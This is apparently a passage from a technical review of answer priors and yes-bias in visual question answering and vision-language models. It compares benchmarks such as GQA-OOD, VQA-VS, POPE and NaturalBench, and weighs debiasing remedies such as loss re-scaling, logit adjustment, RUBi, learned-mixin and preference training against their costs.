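Another model received the correct list of objects in each photograph instead of a detector's output. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. Having fewer training examples therefore does not necessarily make an answer harder to predict. Models may fall back on frequent answers partly because they recognise objects poorly, as expected from the earlier account of sound priors.

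Researchers can use GQA-OOD to test any model trained on GQA without retraining it on a special dataset. GQA-OOD also has a validation set with the same kind of rare answers. Its main limitation is that a program wrote the questions, so their vocabulary and grammar are narrower than in VQA 2.0. Several methods that do well on VQA-CP do not improve tail accuracy on GQA-OOD, which supports the criticism by Teney and colleagues.

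VQA-VS applies the same idea to the human-written questions of VQA 2.0 and covers more than the question type. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, merged the public questions and divided them at random into 70% for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing. They then picked out rare answers from the test questions in nine ways, according to nine possible shortcuts:

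| Source of the shortcut | What could predict the answer |
|---|---|
| Question | Question type; keyword; pair of keywords; question type and keyword |
| Photograph | Key object; pair of key objects |
| Both | Question type and object; keyword and object; question type, keyword and object |

To find the keyword of a question, they chose the word most strongly associated with its answer, using

log [f(w, a) / (f(w) × f(a) / K)],

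where f counts the examples that contain word w, answer a or both, and K is the total number of examples. If a word occurs in 1,000 of 100,000 examples and an answer in 2,000, we would expect them to coincide 20 times by chance. If they coincide 400 times, the value is log 20. Si and colleagues used a similar method for objects, then grouped the questions and selected rare answers by the same rules as GQA-OOD.

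UpDn scored 65.20% on the ordinary test, 32.43% on answers that are rare for the question type, and 33.39% on answers that are rare for the key object. It scored 56.92% on answers that are rare for the combination of question type, keyword and key object. Si and colleagues conclude that models learn all nine shortcuts, but rare answers may also be harder for other reasons. The nine test sets also overlap. About 79% of the questions in the question-type set are also in the key-object set, so the two low scores are largely the same result.

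The design avoids the three faults that Teney and colleagues found. The training frequencies are natural, the validation set contains no information about the rare-answer tests, and researchers run both kinds of test on the same trained model. Si and colleagues also measured how the data used to choose a model affects the results. SSL, a method meant to reduce the language prior, averaged 0.24 points above UpDn when the model was chosen by the rare-answer tests, but 1.18 points below UpDn when it was chosen by ordinary validation data.

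For yes/no questions, however, the rule for rare answers may not work as intended. Suppose a question type has 1,000 questions, of which 800 have the answer "yes", 150 have "no", and 50 are spread evenly over ten other answers such as "cat". The average answer then occurs 83 times, so the limit is 100. "No" is above this limit and counts as frequent, although "yes" is more than five times as common. The rare-answer test would contain only the 50 questions with other answers, so always choosing "yes" over "no" would not lower a model's score on it. If the limit were calculated from "yes" and "no" alone, the test would include the 150 "no" questions.

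## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

Training methods that give less weight to easily guessed answers raise accuracy on VQA-CP, the redivided version of VQA 2.0, by about 8 to 15 points, but most of them lower accuracy on VQA 2.0. Nearly all the improvement on VQA-CP comes from yes/no and number questions, where a model can also score higher by favouring whichever answer was rare in training. Correcting only for how often each answer occurs overall does little to reduce the language prior.

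### Giving rare answers more weight

Guo and colleagues blamed the language prior on skewed answers within each question type, so their remedy, loss re-scaling, weights each answer according to the question type. If N training questions have that type and n of them have the answer, the weight is

μ = (N − n) / n.

In their "how many" example from earlier, the weights are 0.25 for "2" (80% of the answers) and 24 for "4" (4%). Very large weights made training unstable, so Guo and colleagues replace μ with ln(1 + e^μ) and cap the result at 100. The two weights then become 0.83 and 24. (The paper prints a maximum where it describes a cap, which would make every weight at least 100.)

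With only two answers, the unsmoothed formula reverses their frequencies. If a question type has 80 "yes" and 20 "no" answers, the weights are 0.25 and 4, so the "yes" questions have a total weight of 20 and the "no" questions a total of 80. Smoothing changes the totals to 66 and 80, so "no" still counts for slightly more. This small extra weight on the rare answer helps on VQA-CP.

The calculation applies to the softmax version, in which the weight multiplies the loss of every question with that correct answer. In the sigmoid version, each answer has its own loss term, and the weight multiplies that term whether the answer is right or wrong for the question. The score that minimises the term is then the same as without the weight. This may explain why re-scaling alone helped UpDn much more with softmax:

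| UpDn trained with | VQA-CP, sigmoid | VQA-CP, softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 38.80% | 40.49% |
| Answer mask | 41.69% | 40.30% |
| Loss re-scaling | 40.84% | 55.93% |
| Both | 47.09% | 57.02% |

The explanation is incomplete, because re-scaling alone raised LXMERT's accuracy with the sigmoid loss by almost 15 points. The answer mask is an extra layer that learns to identify which answers fit the type of question, so that the network does not answer "yes" to a "how many" question.

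Together, the mask and re-scaling raised the accuracy of the sigmoid version of UpDn from 42.31% to 68.42% on yes/no questions in VQA-CP. When the model was trained and tested on VQA 2.0, they lowered its accuracy from 80.59% to 64.22% on yes/no questions and from 62.07% to 55.50% overall. The question-only model of Agrawal and colleagues, which receives no image, scored 67.95% on the same yes/no questions, higher than the re-scaled network. The softmax version gained more than the sigmoid version, but its loss on VQA 2.0 is unknown because Guo and colleagues report VQA 2.0 scores only for the sigmoid version.

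### Resampling and other ways of weighting

Instead of changing the weights, researchers can draw examples with rare answers more often. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of doing this on VQA-CP. Accuracy rose from 38.46% to 40.38% when all answers were made equally common across the whole dataset, and to 42.11% when they were made equally common within each question type and the question types kept their original frequencies. We would expect balancing within question types to work better if the skew in P(A|Q) is the main problem.

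Both kinds of resampling lowered accuracy on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, by 4.0 and 2.8 points. Balancing all answers also makes yes/no questions very rare in training, since "yes" and "no" are only two of thousands of answers. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.85% to 57.99%, but part of that gain could have come from the network guessing more randomly because it had seen few such questions.

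Another remedy is to weight each example by how hard its answer is to guess. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained a model to predict the answer from the question type alone. They then gave each example a weight of 1 minus the probability that this model assigned to the correct answer. UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP rose only from 39.18% to 40.06%.

Weighting by difficulty needs examples that contradict the shortcut. Clark and colleagues showed this with a network that sorted sentence pairs into three classes. They added a symbol that almost never matched the correct class, so a model could use it to rule out one class. The simple model gave the correct class a probability of about 50% on nearly every example, which made the weights almost equal. On a test with random symbols, weighting raised accuracy from 68.06% to 70.36%, while a method that combined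 the two models' predictions reached 77.33%.

When a large network fits every training example almost perfectly, all the losses are close to zero, so reweighting them changes little. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason to change the scores instead of the weights. The problem also fits the earlier finding of Sagawa and colleagues that large networks could do badly on minority groups even when each group counted equally in the loss.

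Another approach changes only the order of the training examples. Teney and colleagues, whose model won the 2017 VQA Challenge, kept the two members of each complementary pair in the same training batch. They expected the opposite answers to pull the weights in different directions, so that the network would learn the difference between the two photographs. Overall accuracy on VQA 2.0 was 63.15% with this arrangement and 63.16% with random shuffling, which they call inconclusive.

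They found slightly better accuracy on pairs, and consider the advantage clearer in a second comparison without extra training data. In that comparison, the share of pairs with two correct answers was 28.66% with paired batches and 28.53% without, and overall accuracy differed by 0.16 points. These differences are weak evidence because the standard deviation of overall accuracy between runs was up to 0.14 points. The method adds almost no overhead, but it requires a dataset that already contains such pairs.

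### Subtracting the prior

Logit adjustment corrects a network's scores for the frequency of each class. Menon and colleagues derive it from the goal of minimising the balanced error, which is 100% minus the balanced accuracy. Under this measure, the frequency of a class should not affect the prediction, so the best choice is the class y that makes the input x most probable. By Bayes' theorem,

P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / P(y).

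Since P(x) is the same for every class, the best choice is the class with the highest P(y | x) / P(y). A softmax network estimates P(y | x) as proportional to exp(z_y), where z_y is the score of class y. Taking logarithms gives the rule

choose the class with the highest z_y − τ ln P(y),

where τ is 1 if the network's probabilities are accurate.

When 80% of the answers are "yes" and 20% are "no", the correction adds 0.22 to the score of "yes" and 1.61 to that of "no". The difference is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the network answers "yes" only if it originally gave "yes" a probability above 80%. If it originally gave "yes" 70%, the correction lowers that to about 37% and the answer becomes "no".

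A remedy's effect on accuracy depends on the test. For the ideal observer in the earlier worked example, subtracting the prior removes the bias towards "yes". The observer's accuracy falls from 85% to 78% when 80% of the answers are "yes", and rises from 55% to 78% when only 20% are.

A network may favour the frequent answer less than its training frequencies would justify, as does the model that was right on 90% of "yes" questions and 60% of "no" questions. If its scores otherwise reflect the evidence correctly, the full correction would bias it towards "no", leaving it right on about 65% of "yes" questions and 88% of "no" questions. A τ of about 0.57 would remove the original bias without reversing it. Menon and colleagues recommend adjusting τ because neural networks' probabilities are often inaccurate.

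*Prior2Posterior* (2024) addresses the same problem by dividing by the network's own average prediction for each class instead of the class frequency. This improved image classification accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points across twelve combinations of method and dataset.

Researchers can also build the correction into training. They add τ ln P(y) to each score when computing the loss and leave it out when the network makes predictions. The added term already accounts for the class frequencies, so the network's own scores have less reason to reproduce them. Menon and colleagues tested both forms on image datasets with imbalanced classes:

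| Balanced error | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.16% | 61.64% | 53.11% | 38.66% |
| Correction after training, τ = 1 | 22.60% | 58.24% | 49.66% | 33.98% |
| Correction during training, τ = 1 | 22.33% | 56.11% | 48.89% | 33.64% |

Correcting a trained network achieves most of the improvement without retraining. It lowered the error on CIFAR-10 to 19.08% with the best τ.

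An older remedy divides the weight vector of each class by its length. It works only if common classes have longer vectors. Menon and colleagues found that they did after training with gradient descent with momentum, but not after training with Adam, so the method is a doubtful choice for VQA models trained with Adamax, a variant of Adam.

Correcting for class imbalance twice can lower overall accuracy. Menon and colleagues warn against adjusting the scores of a network whose loss already included the correction. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a similar problem on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-100. Adding balanced resampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on rare classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on frequent classes from 62.4% to 48.7% and overall from 47.2% to 45.0%.

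### Why correcting P(A) is not enough

In VQA 2.0, "yes" and "no" each make up about 19% of the answers. Logit adjustment based on P(A) therefore adds the same amount to both scores, so it never changes a "yes" to a "no". If "yes" is right for 98% of the questions about clocks, a network that has learned this will still score "yes" above "no" by the same margin on those questions.

The correction would, however, change how "yes" and "no" compare with other answers. An answer with a frequency of 0.02% would gain ln(0.19/0.0002), or about 6.9, relative to "yes". If a network gave "yes" a probability of 60% and "candles" 0.1% on a yes/no question, it would then answer "candles". Jolly and colleagues found that networks rarely confuse yes/no questions with other questions, so a full correction could introduce errors that are now rare.

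To reduce the language prior, the correction has to use P(A|Q). For an answer a, a question q and a photograph v, Bayes' theorem gives

P(a | q, v) / P(a | q) = P(v | a, q) / P(v | q).

Dividing the network's predicted answer probabilities by P(A|Q), the distribution of answers given the question, leaves the evidence from the photograph. For the clock questions, this shifts the log-odds between "yes" and "no" by ln(98/2), or 3.9. Like the reweighting described earlier, the division cannot help a trained network that has ignored the photograph. Using P(A|Q) during training is more promising, because the network can still learn to use the photograph.

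### Training against a model that guesses

Clark and colleagues do this by training two models together. A bias-only model, trained beforehand, predicts the answer from one of 65 question types. During training, the main network's probabilities p are combined with the bias-only model's probabilities b:

combined prediction = softmax(ln p + ln b).

This bias product has the same form as logit adjustment during training, except that it uses P(A|Q) for the question type instead of P(A). After training, the main network answers alone.

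Suppose b assigns 98% to "yes" and 2% to "no", and the main network has no preference. The combined prediction is 98% "yes". When "yes" is correct, the loss is 0.02 nats, so the main network learns little from the example. When "no" is correct, the loss is 3.9 nats, and the main network must favour "no" by more than 49 to 1 for the combined prediction to be right. It can do this reliably only by using information that the question type doesn't contain, such as the photograph or other words in the question.

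The formula assumes that, once the answer is known, the question type carries no information about the rest of the example. When this is false, the main network can learn where the bias-only model is likely to be wrong and cancel out its prediction. In an artificial three-class task, the main network assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the class suggested by a useless cue, while an unbiased model would have assigned 33%. On VQA-CP, the bias product raised accuracy only from 39.18% to 39.93%.

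Clark and colleagues therefore let the network decide how far to trust the bias-only model:

combined prediction = softmax(ln p + g ln b),

where g is a positive number that the network computes for each example. They call this the learned-mixin. For the question "Is this a black bear?", g was 4.65, so the usual answer "no" counted heavily. For "Is this a photo or painting?", which has the same question type but is not a yes/no question, g was 0.00.

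The network can also set g to zero everywhere and learn the prior itself, which defeats the purpose. To discourage this, LMH adds a penalty when the bias-only part of the prediction is close to uniform. On VQA-CP, the learned-mixin scored 48.69% and LMH scored 52.05%. Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test set, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

RUBi trains a question-only branch alongside the main network. The branch takes the whole question as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each answer, which multiplies the main network's score for that answer during training. Cadene and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the color of a banana. If the banana is yellow, the branch raises the probability of "yellow" from 80% to 94%, and the loss falls from 0.22 to 0.06 nats. If the banana is green, the branch lowers the probability of "green",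 and the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20 nats. Training therefore gives less weight to examples whose answers can be guessed from the question and more weight to exceptions.

A separate loss trains the branch to predict the answer from the question. Cadene and colleagues do not let this loss change the question encoder that the branch shares with the main network, since that would teach the encoder the language prior. They discard the branch after training. Over five runs, RUBi raised their network's accuracy on VQA-CP from 38.46% to an average of 47.11%. Without the separate loss, accuracy still reached 46.11%, but when they applied RUBi to UpDn, removing the loss lowered accuracy by almost 5 points.

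### What the gains cost on ordinary questions

The table compares the methods on both datasets. Each VQA 2.0 score comes from a network retrained on that dataset. The RUBi rows come from Cadene and colleagues, who used a different base network, and all other rows come from runs by Guo and colleagues.

| Method | VQA-CP, yes/no | VQA-CP, other | VQA-CP, all | VQA 2.0, yes/no | VQA 2.0, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
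| UpDn | 42.31% | 44.35% | 38.80% | 80.59% | 62.07% |
| UpDn, mask and re-scaling | 68.42% | 42.88% | 47.09% | 64.22% | 55.50% |
| Learned-mixin | 73.65% | 42.82% | 51.68% | 80.37% | 61.92% |
| LMH | 70.29% | 44.86% | 52.15% | 74.18% | 59.07% |
| RUBi's base network | 42.85% | 43.20% | 38.46% | not given | 63.10% |
| RUBi | 68.65% | 43.18% | 47.11% | not given | 61.16% |

The learned-mixin seems to offer the best balance, gaining 13 points on VQA-CP with almost no loss on VQA 2.0. In these runs, LMH's extra penalty adds half a point on VQA-CP but lowers the VQA 2.0 score by 3 points. Retraining can hide part of the loss on VQA 2.0, however, as *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* warned.

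The results also vary between implementations. CSS, which trains on altered examples, was combined with LMH in its original paper and scored 73.25% on VQA 2.0 yes/no questions. Guo and colleagues ran the same combination and got 42.16%, which is lower than always answering "yes" would score.

Some loss of accuracy on ordinary data is unavoidable when the prior is still correct there, because a good prior helps whenever the photograph is unclear. Clark and colleagues also point out that the main network learns little from examples the bias-only model already answers correctly, which in effect shrinks the training set. Ideally, the network would still have to solve those examples, but without relying on the bias. They saw the same trade-off in reading comprehension, where LMH raised the score on a test with misleading sentences from 42.54% to 51.84% but lowered it on ordinary passages from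 80.61% to 75.94%.

### Whether the gains come from the photograph

None of the methods in the table improved accuracy on "other" questions in VQA-CP by more than about half a point. If they had made the networks much better at using photographs, we would expect a larger improvement there. The gains are on yes/no and number questions, where there are few possible answers and favouring the rare ones raises accuracy. Inverted guessing, which uses no photograph, scored 83.25% on the yes/no questions, more than any method in the table.

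There is more direct evidence on two methods, HINT and SCR, which train a network to respond more strongly to the image regions that people consider relevant to the question. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated the training with irrelevant regions and with randomly chosen regions.

| Training of UpDn | VQA-CP, training set | VQA-CP, test | VQA 2.0, validation |
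|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| HINT, relevant regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| HINT, new random regions each epoch | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |
| Penalty on all answers, 1% of examples | 78.0% | 48.9% | 62.6% |

The choice of region made almost no difference to the test score, and the results for SCR were similar. The remaining differences between versions were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues also checked how often the region that most affected a correct answer was among the three most relevant ones. Training with relevant regions made this more common than training with the others, but it was still true for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

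The method in the last row adds no visual information. Shrestha and colleagues added a loss for a fixed 1% of the training examples that pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. This worked as well as HINT on VQA-CP and reduced accuracy less on VQA 2.0. They conclude that the gains come from regularization, meaning that the network fits the training data less closely and loses some of the language prior.

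The experiment clearly refutes the claim that HINT and SCR gain accuracy by directing the network to relevant regions. The explanation that the network forgets the prior is less certain. At the minimum of the combined loss, the penalty would halve every answer's score on the examples it covers, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. The benefit must therefore come from how the penalty changes the course of training, which Shrestha and colleagues did not trace.

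Shrestha and colleagues did not test RUBi or LMH, which are designed to discount guessable answers and might work differently. But Han and colleagues found that LMH helped even a network that received no question, which suggests that LMH may work similarly to the tested remedies. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy alongside test accuracy, because a network that had learned to use the photograph should not need to do much worse on its training data.

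### Rebalancing pretrained networks

Pretraining may reduce the accuracy lost on VQA 2.0. Guo and colleagues applied loss re-scaling to LXMERT, which had been pretrained on a large collection of images and sentences. Its accuracy rose from 51.78% to 66.40% on VQA-CP and fell from 73.06% to 69.76% on VQA 2.0. On VQA 2.0's yes/no questions, it fell by 3 points, compared with 16 for UpDn. Pretraining may not explain the whole difference, because UpDn used the answer mask, which may have caused part of its drop, and LXMERT did not. LXMERT's accuracy on "other" questions in VQA-CP hardly changed, from 61.20% to 61.41%, so the doubts about where the gains come from apply to it as well.

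Rebalancing also cannot replace missing examples. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model: Heavy Fine-Tuning Hurts* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes each class looks the same in training and in use. A rare class may have too few training examples to represent the variety of inputs the network will later receive. Subtracting the prior then makes the network predict the rare class more often, but does not help it recognise unfamiliar examples of that class.

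## Do current vision-language models still lean towards yes?

Some do, but the lean now varies by model. LLaVA-1.5 7B, an open model from 2023, answers "yes" to 86% of the questions in a test where "yes" is right for half. Qwen3.5, an open model from 2026, has little preference for either word, but when asked to compare two objects, it answers far too often that they differ.

### From an answer list to generated text

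The VQA models described so far chose from a fixed list of answers and learned from one public dataset, so researchers could count how often "yes" was the right answer in training. Current vision-language models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They usually join an image encoder to a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Developers train the combined model on captioned images, then on questions and requests with suitable answers (instruction tuning). Many add preference training, in which the model learns to favour one of two answers to the same question.

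"Yes" is now one of thousands of tokens that can begin an answer, and no single frequency corresponds to the old answer prior, P(A). A model could pick up a lean towards "yes" at any stage of training, and developers seldom publish the data. Researchers can still measure the lean easily by comparing the yes-rate, the share of questions that the model answers "yes", with the share for which "yes" is right.

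### Tests in which a constant answer fails

POPE shows a model a photograph and asks whether a certain object is in it. The object is present in half of the questions, so always answering "yes" scores 50%. The designers chose the absent objects at random in one version, by how common they are in the dataset in another, and by how well they fit the scene in a third. For a photograph with a dining table and chairs, the absent object might be an airplane in the first version, a car in the second and a couch in the third.

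HallusionBench and NaturalBench use pairs, like the complementary pairs in VQA 2.0, so a model that always gives the same answer gets no pair completely right. HallusionBench, which includes charts and optical illusions, changes a detail of the question or the image so that the right answer changes. NaturalBench uses the same questions for two similar images.

In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5 7B on these benchmarks and several others, including Winoground, where the model must say whether a caption fits an image. Some of the captions differ only in word order.

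| Test | "Yes" is right | Model answers "yes" | Accuracy | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, random objects | 50% | 49.7% | 90.4% | no pairs |
| POPE, common objects | 50% | 52.1% | 88.0% | no pairs |
| POPE, objects that fit the scene | 50% | 57.9% | 82.2% | no pairs |
| HallusionBench | 42.2% | 89.8% | 45.6% | 9.8% |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 85.7% | 60.2% | 21.6% |
| Winoground | 50% | 95.4% | 53.4% | 7.4% |

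If half of the right answers are "yes" and the model always answers "yes" or "no", its accuracy on the "yes" questions is

accuracy + yes-rate − 50%.

On NaturalBench, LLaVA-1.5 7B is therefore right on about 96% of the "yes" questions but only 25% of the "no" questions. On all three versions of POPE, it correctly answers "yes" for about 90% of the objects that are present. It also wrongly answers "yes" for 9% of absent objects when they are chosen at random, 14% when they are common and 26% when they fit the scene. The surplus of "yes" answers in the third version therefore comes from plausible objects, and a general preference for "yes" would not explain why the other two versions have almost no surplus.

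Other models lean less towards "yes". The 13-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" to 61% of the questions in NaturalBench. Qwen2-VL 7B, from 2024, answers about 75% of them correctly, so it cannot have answered "yes" to more than about 75%. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report in *VAPR* that Qwen2-VL and its successor Qwen2.5-VL favour "yes" on this test. Larger commercial models can lean too, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the yes/no video task described earlier.

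### Leaning towards a word or towards a conclusion

Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, tested eight open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen3.5. They used 670 questions about whether two things in a photograph have the same color or material. They asked each question twice, once with "same" and once with "different", so the two answers should be opposites.

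A model that always answers "yes" contradicts itself whenever a question is asked in both wordings. LLaVA-1.5 contradicted itself on 91.6% of the questions and Qwen3.5 on only 5.7%. But Qwen3.5 leaned heavily towards concluding that the objects differ, since it was right on 97.0% of the pairs that differed and 25.6% of those that matched. A model that always draws this conclusion never contradicts itself, because it answers "no" to the first wording and "yes" to the second. Qwen3.5's yes-rate over both wordings would therefore be close to half and would hide the lean.

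Five of the eight models leaned towards "different" and three towards "same". Qwen3.5 had the strongest lean and also the highest accuracy, at 79.1%, because three quarters of the pairs in the test differ. A model that always concluded "different" would have scored 75%.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) makes a similar distinction for questions without images. Using 1.35 million trials with ten leading language models on twenty moral dilemmas, it separates a preference for a verdict from a preference for the word "yes" or "no" and from a preference for whichever option appears first. The largest apparent biases were almost entirely about the form of the answer, but several of the newest models strongly favored a particular verdict, which the usual test of reversing the question hardly revealed. This is only indirect evidence about vision, because moral questions have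 no photograph to settle them.

A model can perceive two objects correctly and still compare them wrongly. Wu and Latecki asked the models to describe each object separately, then compared the two descriptions with a fixed rule. The rule gave the right answer for 66.3% of the questions the models had got wrong. Giving the models enlarged crops of the two objects raised accuracy only from 68.2% to 69.3%.

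Wu and Latecki also moved the threshold between "yes" and "no" separately for each attribute and wording. This raised average accuracy on a larger set of 957 questions from 72.4% to 83.0%, so the models' probabilities contained information that their answers did not use. They chose the thresholds using the test's own correct answers, so 83.0% is an upper limit, and part of the gain may come from fitting the surplus of "different" pairs. A calibration method that needs no correct answers did not help, with an average accuracy of 72.1%.

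### Whether misplaced attention is the cause

Chan and colleagues suggest that models lean towards yes because system tokens (a start marker and standard opening instructions) leave too little attention for both the image and the question. The input to LLaVA-1.5 consists of these tokens, image tokens and the tokens of the question. According to earlier work that Chan and colleagues cite, system tokens often receive more than 70% of the attention in such models, although they carry little information.

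To test the idea, they changed the last eight of the model's 32 layers. They set the attention on the system tokens to zero and divided it between the image and the question in proportion to what each already had:

new αᵣ = αᵣ + αₛ × αᵣ / (α_image + α_question),

where αₛ is the attention on the system tokens and αᵣ the attention on either recipient. If the system tokens had 70%, the image 20% and the question 10%, the image would end up with about 67% and the question with 33%.

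The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5 7B. MME mostly tests whether a model recognises things such as landmarks, films and artworks. The first two columns of results come from Chan and colleagues, and the other three can be calculated from them, assuming every answer was "yes" or "no". Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no", whichever answer it prefers.

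| Test | Yes-rate | Accuracy | Right on "yes" | Right on "no" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 89.8% → 59.6% | 45.6% → 53.3% | 92% → 65% | 12% → 45% | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| NaturalBench | 85.7% → 66.7% | 60.2% → 66.0% | 96% → 83% | 25% → 49% | 1.1 → 0.9 |
| Winoground | 95.4% → 75.4% | 53.4% → 57.9% | 99% → 83% | 8% → 33% | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| POPE, objects that fit the scene | 57.9% → 45.5% | 82.2% → 85.1% | 90% → 81% | 74% → 90% | 1.9 → 2.1 |
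| MME | 42.3% → 29.0% | 79.0% → 72.8% | 71% → 52% | 87% → 94% | 1.7 → 1.6 |

The intervention made "no" more common on every test but had no consistent effect on d′, so it mainly moved the threshold. Accuracy rose where the model had answered "yes" too often and fell on MME, where it had already answered "no" too often. On HallusionBench, accuracy rose to 53.3%, still below the 57.8% that always answering "no" would give.

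Chan and colleagues explain the exception differently. They argue that attention to system tokens makes the model more likely to rely on a coarse impression of its input, which is enough to recognise a landmark but not to tell two similar images apart. As evidence, they report that the internal representations of image and text became less similar after the intervention. Their explanation may be partly right, but a shift in the threshold is enough to explain the pattern of gains and losses.

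Two of their other results also suggest that the intervention changed the threshold for answering "yes". On NaturalBench questions with the options A and B, it raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. A model that had become better at seeing details should have improved more. When asked whether a picture of a pizza topped with strawberries showed a normal scene, the model answered "yes" before the intervention and "no" after it, but described the topping as unusual both times.

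The experiments weaken the common view that models say "yes" because they attend too little to the image. Moving all the system attention to the image lowered the yes-rate on HallusionBench to 65.8%, but moving it to the question lowered the rate to 39.1%. Removing the system attention without giving it to anything else left the rate at 89.3%, and doubling the image attention in selected parts of the model left it at 88.2%.

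The effect may be specific to a few models. It was similar in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, which uses the same language model with better training data and sharper images. In LLaVA-1.5 13B, the same intervention raised the yes-rate on NaturalBench from 61.3% to 65.8%. In Qwen2-VL 7B, the intervention changed accuracy by less than half a point on each of the six benchmarks tested.

### Whether the training data are the cause

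The more common explanation is that instruction data contain too many questions whose answer is "yes". Chan and colleagues object that researchers have mentioned this only tentatively and have not adequately investigated how the lean arises. The two explanations are compatible, because a model also learns from its training data how to distribute attention.

Wadhawan and colleagues say that LLaVA's public instruction data contain more affirmative than negative answers. This fits the 7B model's strong lean towards yes, but the 13B version leans much less, so the data cannot fully explain it. A direct test would train copies of one model on instruction sets of equal size that differ only in the share of "no" answers. Goyal and colleagues came close to such a test for older models when they compared VQA 1.0 with half of VQA 2.0.

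Wadhawan and colleagues balanced the answers during preference training, a later stage. They took about 30,000 questions with correct answers from LLaVA's instruction data and had GPT-4o turn each answer into a wrong one of similar style and length. For example, "four planes" became "six planes". Among the yes/no questions they selected, "yes" and "no" were correct equally often.

They then trained models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families with direct preference optimisation. Its loss for a question with preferred answer w and rejected answer l is

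−ln σ(β [ln(p(w)/p(l)) − ln(p₀(w)/p₀(l))]),

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, β is a positive constant and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the correct answer more strongly than it did before.

All three model families favoured "yes" on NaturalBench before preference training. Afterwards, the lean was weaker, and some models, most clearly LLaVA-1.5 13B, answered "no" more often than "yes".

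The balance between "yes" and "no" does not obviously explain this change. Suppose the rejected answer to a yes/no question differs from the preferred one only in swapping the two words. At the start of training, p equals p₀, so the expression in square brackets is zero for every question, however strongly the model leans. Questions answered "yes" and questions answered "no" then have equal and opposite effects on the general lean, which cancel out. Ordinary training with cross-entropy, by contrast, does correct a model that predicts "yes" too often, as the formula for the bias gradient showed.

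Wadhawan and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the same data:

| Model and training | NaturalBench | POPE | CV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 14.9 | 86.0 | 62.5 |
| with ordinary fine-tuning | 13.7 | 83.9 | 61.5 |
| with preference training | 18.2 | 86.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 32.0 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| with ordinary fine-tuning | 23.8 | 82.8 | 69.4 |
| with preference training | 32.8 | 86.9 | 81.1 |

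Ordinary fine-tuning on equally balanced answers lowered every score in the table, so balance alone does not explain the gains. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that the models overfit because the dataset was so small, which could have hidden a benefit from the balance.

### Whether accuracy rose or only the threshold moved

Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the weaker lean towards "yes" to better perception and reasoning. Because "yes" and "no" are right equally often on NaturalBench, these improvements would be expected to bring a model's answers closer to an even split. But if a model answers "no" more often than "yes", its threshold for answering "yes" has also changed.

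The higher NaturalBench score is compatible with either explanation. The scores in the table are so low that they evidently count a group of questions only if every answer is right, and shifting the threshold can raise such a score considerably. In the attention experiment, the share of NaturalBench pairs with two right answers rose from 21.6% to 34.6% although d′ fell slightly. If mistakes within a pair were independent, a model that answered 96% of "yes" questions and 25% of "no" questions correctly would get both answers right in 24% of pairs. At 83% and 49%, it would do so in 41% of pairs.

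POPE scores should depend less on the threshold, because LLaVA-1.5 has little bias towards either answer on two of the benchmark's three versions. The 13B model's score rose by only 0.3 points, and the 7B model's fell from 85.9 to 85.4. Neither change suggests that the models became much better at detecting objects. The gain of 2.1 points on CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial relations, is better evidence of improvement, since a preference for "no" would not help with a counting question. Preference training probably both shifted the threshold and improved the models, but measuring how much each effect contributed would require separate accuracies for "yes" and "no" questions.

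### When the usual answer overrides the image

Models can also answer "yes" wrongly because of what they know about the world. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, for example by giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all made no mistakes when identifying the unaltered subjects and answering counting questions about them.

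On the altered images, the models' average accuracy was 17.05%, and they gave the usual answer, such as four legs for the dog, 75.70% of the time. The average accuracy covers seven kinds of image, including optical illusions, on which the models did about as well as chance. On animals alone, accuracy was 2.12%.

The researchers also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right on all the original images, where the answer was "yes", and on 25.11% of the altered images, where it was "no". A strong yes-bias could produce this gap, but it cannot be the main cause, because the models made the same mistake when they had to give a number. Asking whether the dog has five legs would separate the two explanations, because a model with a yes-bias would correctly answer "yes", and a model that relied on its knowledge of dogs would answer "no".

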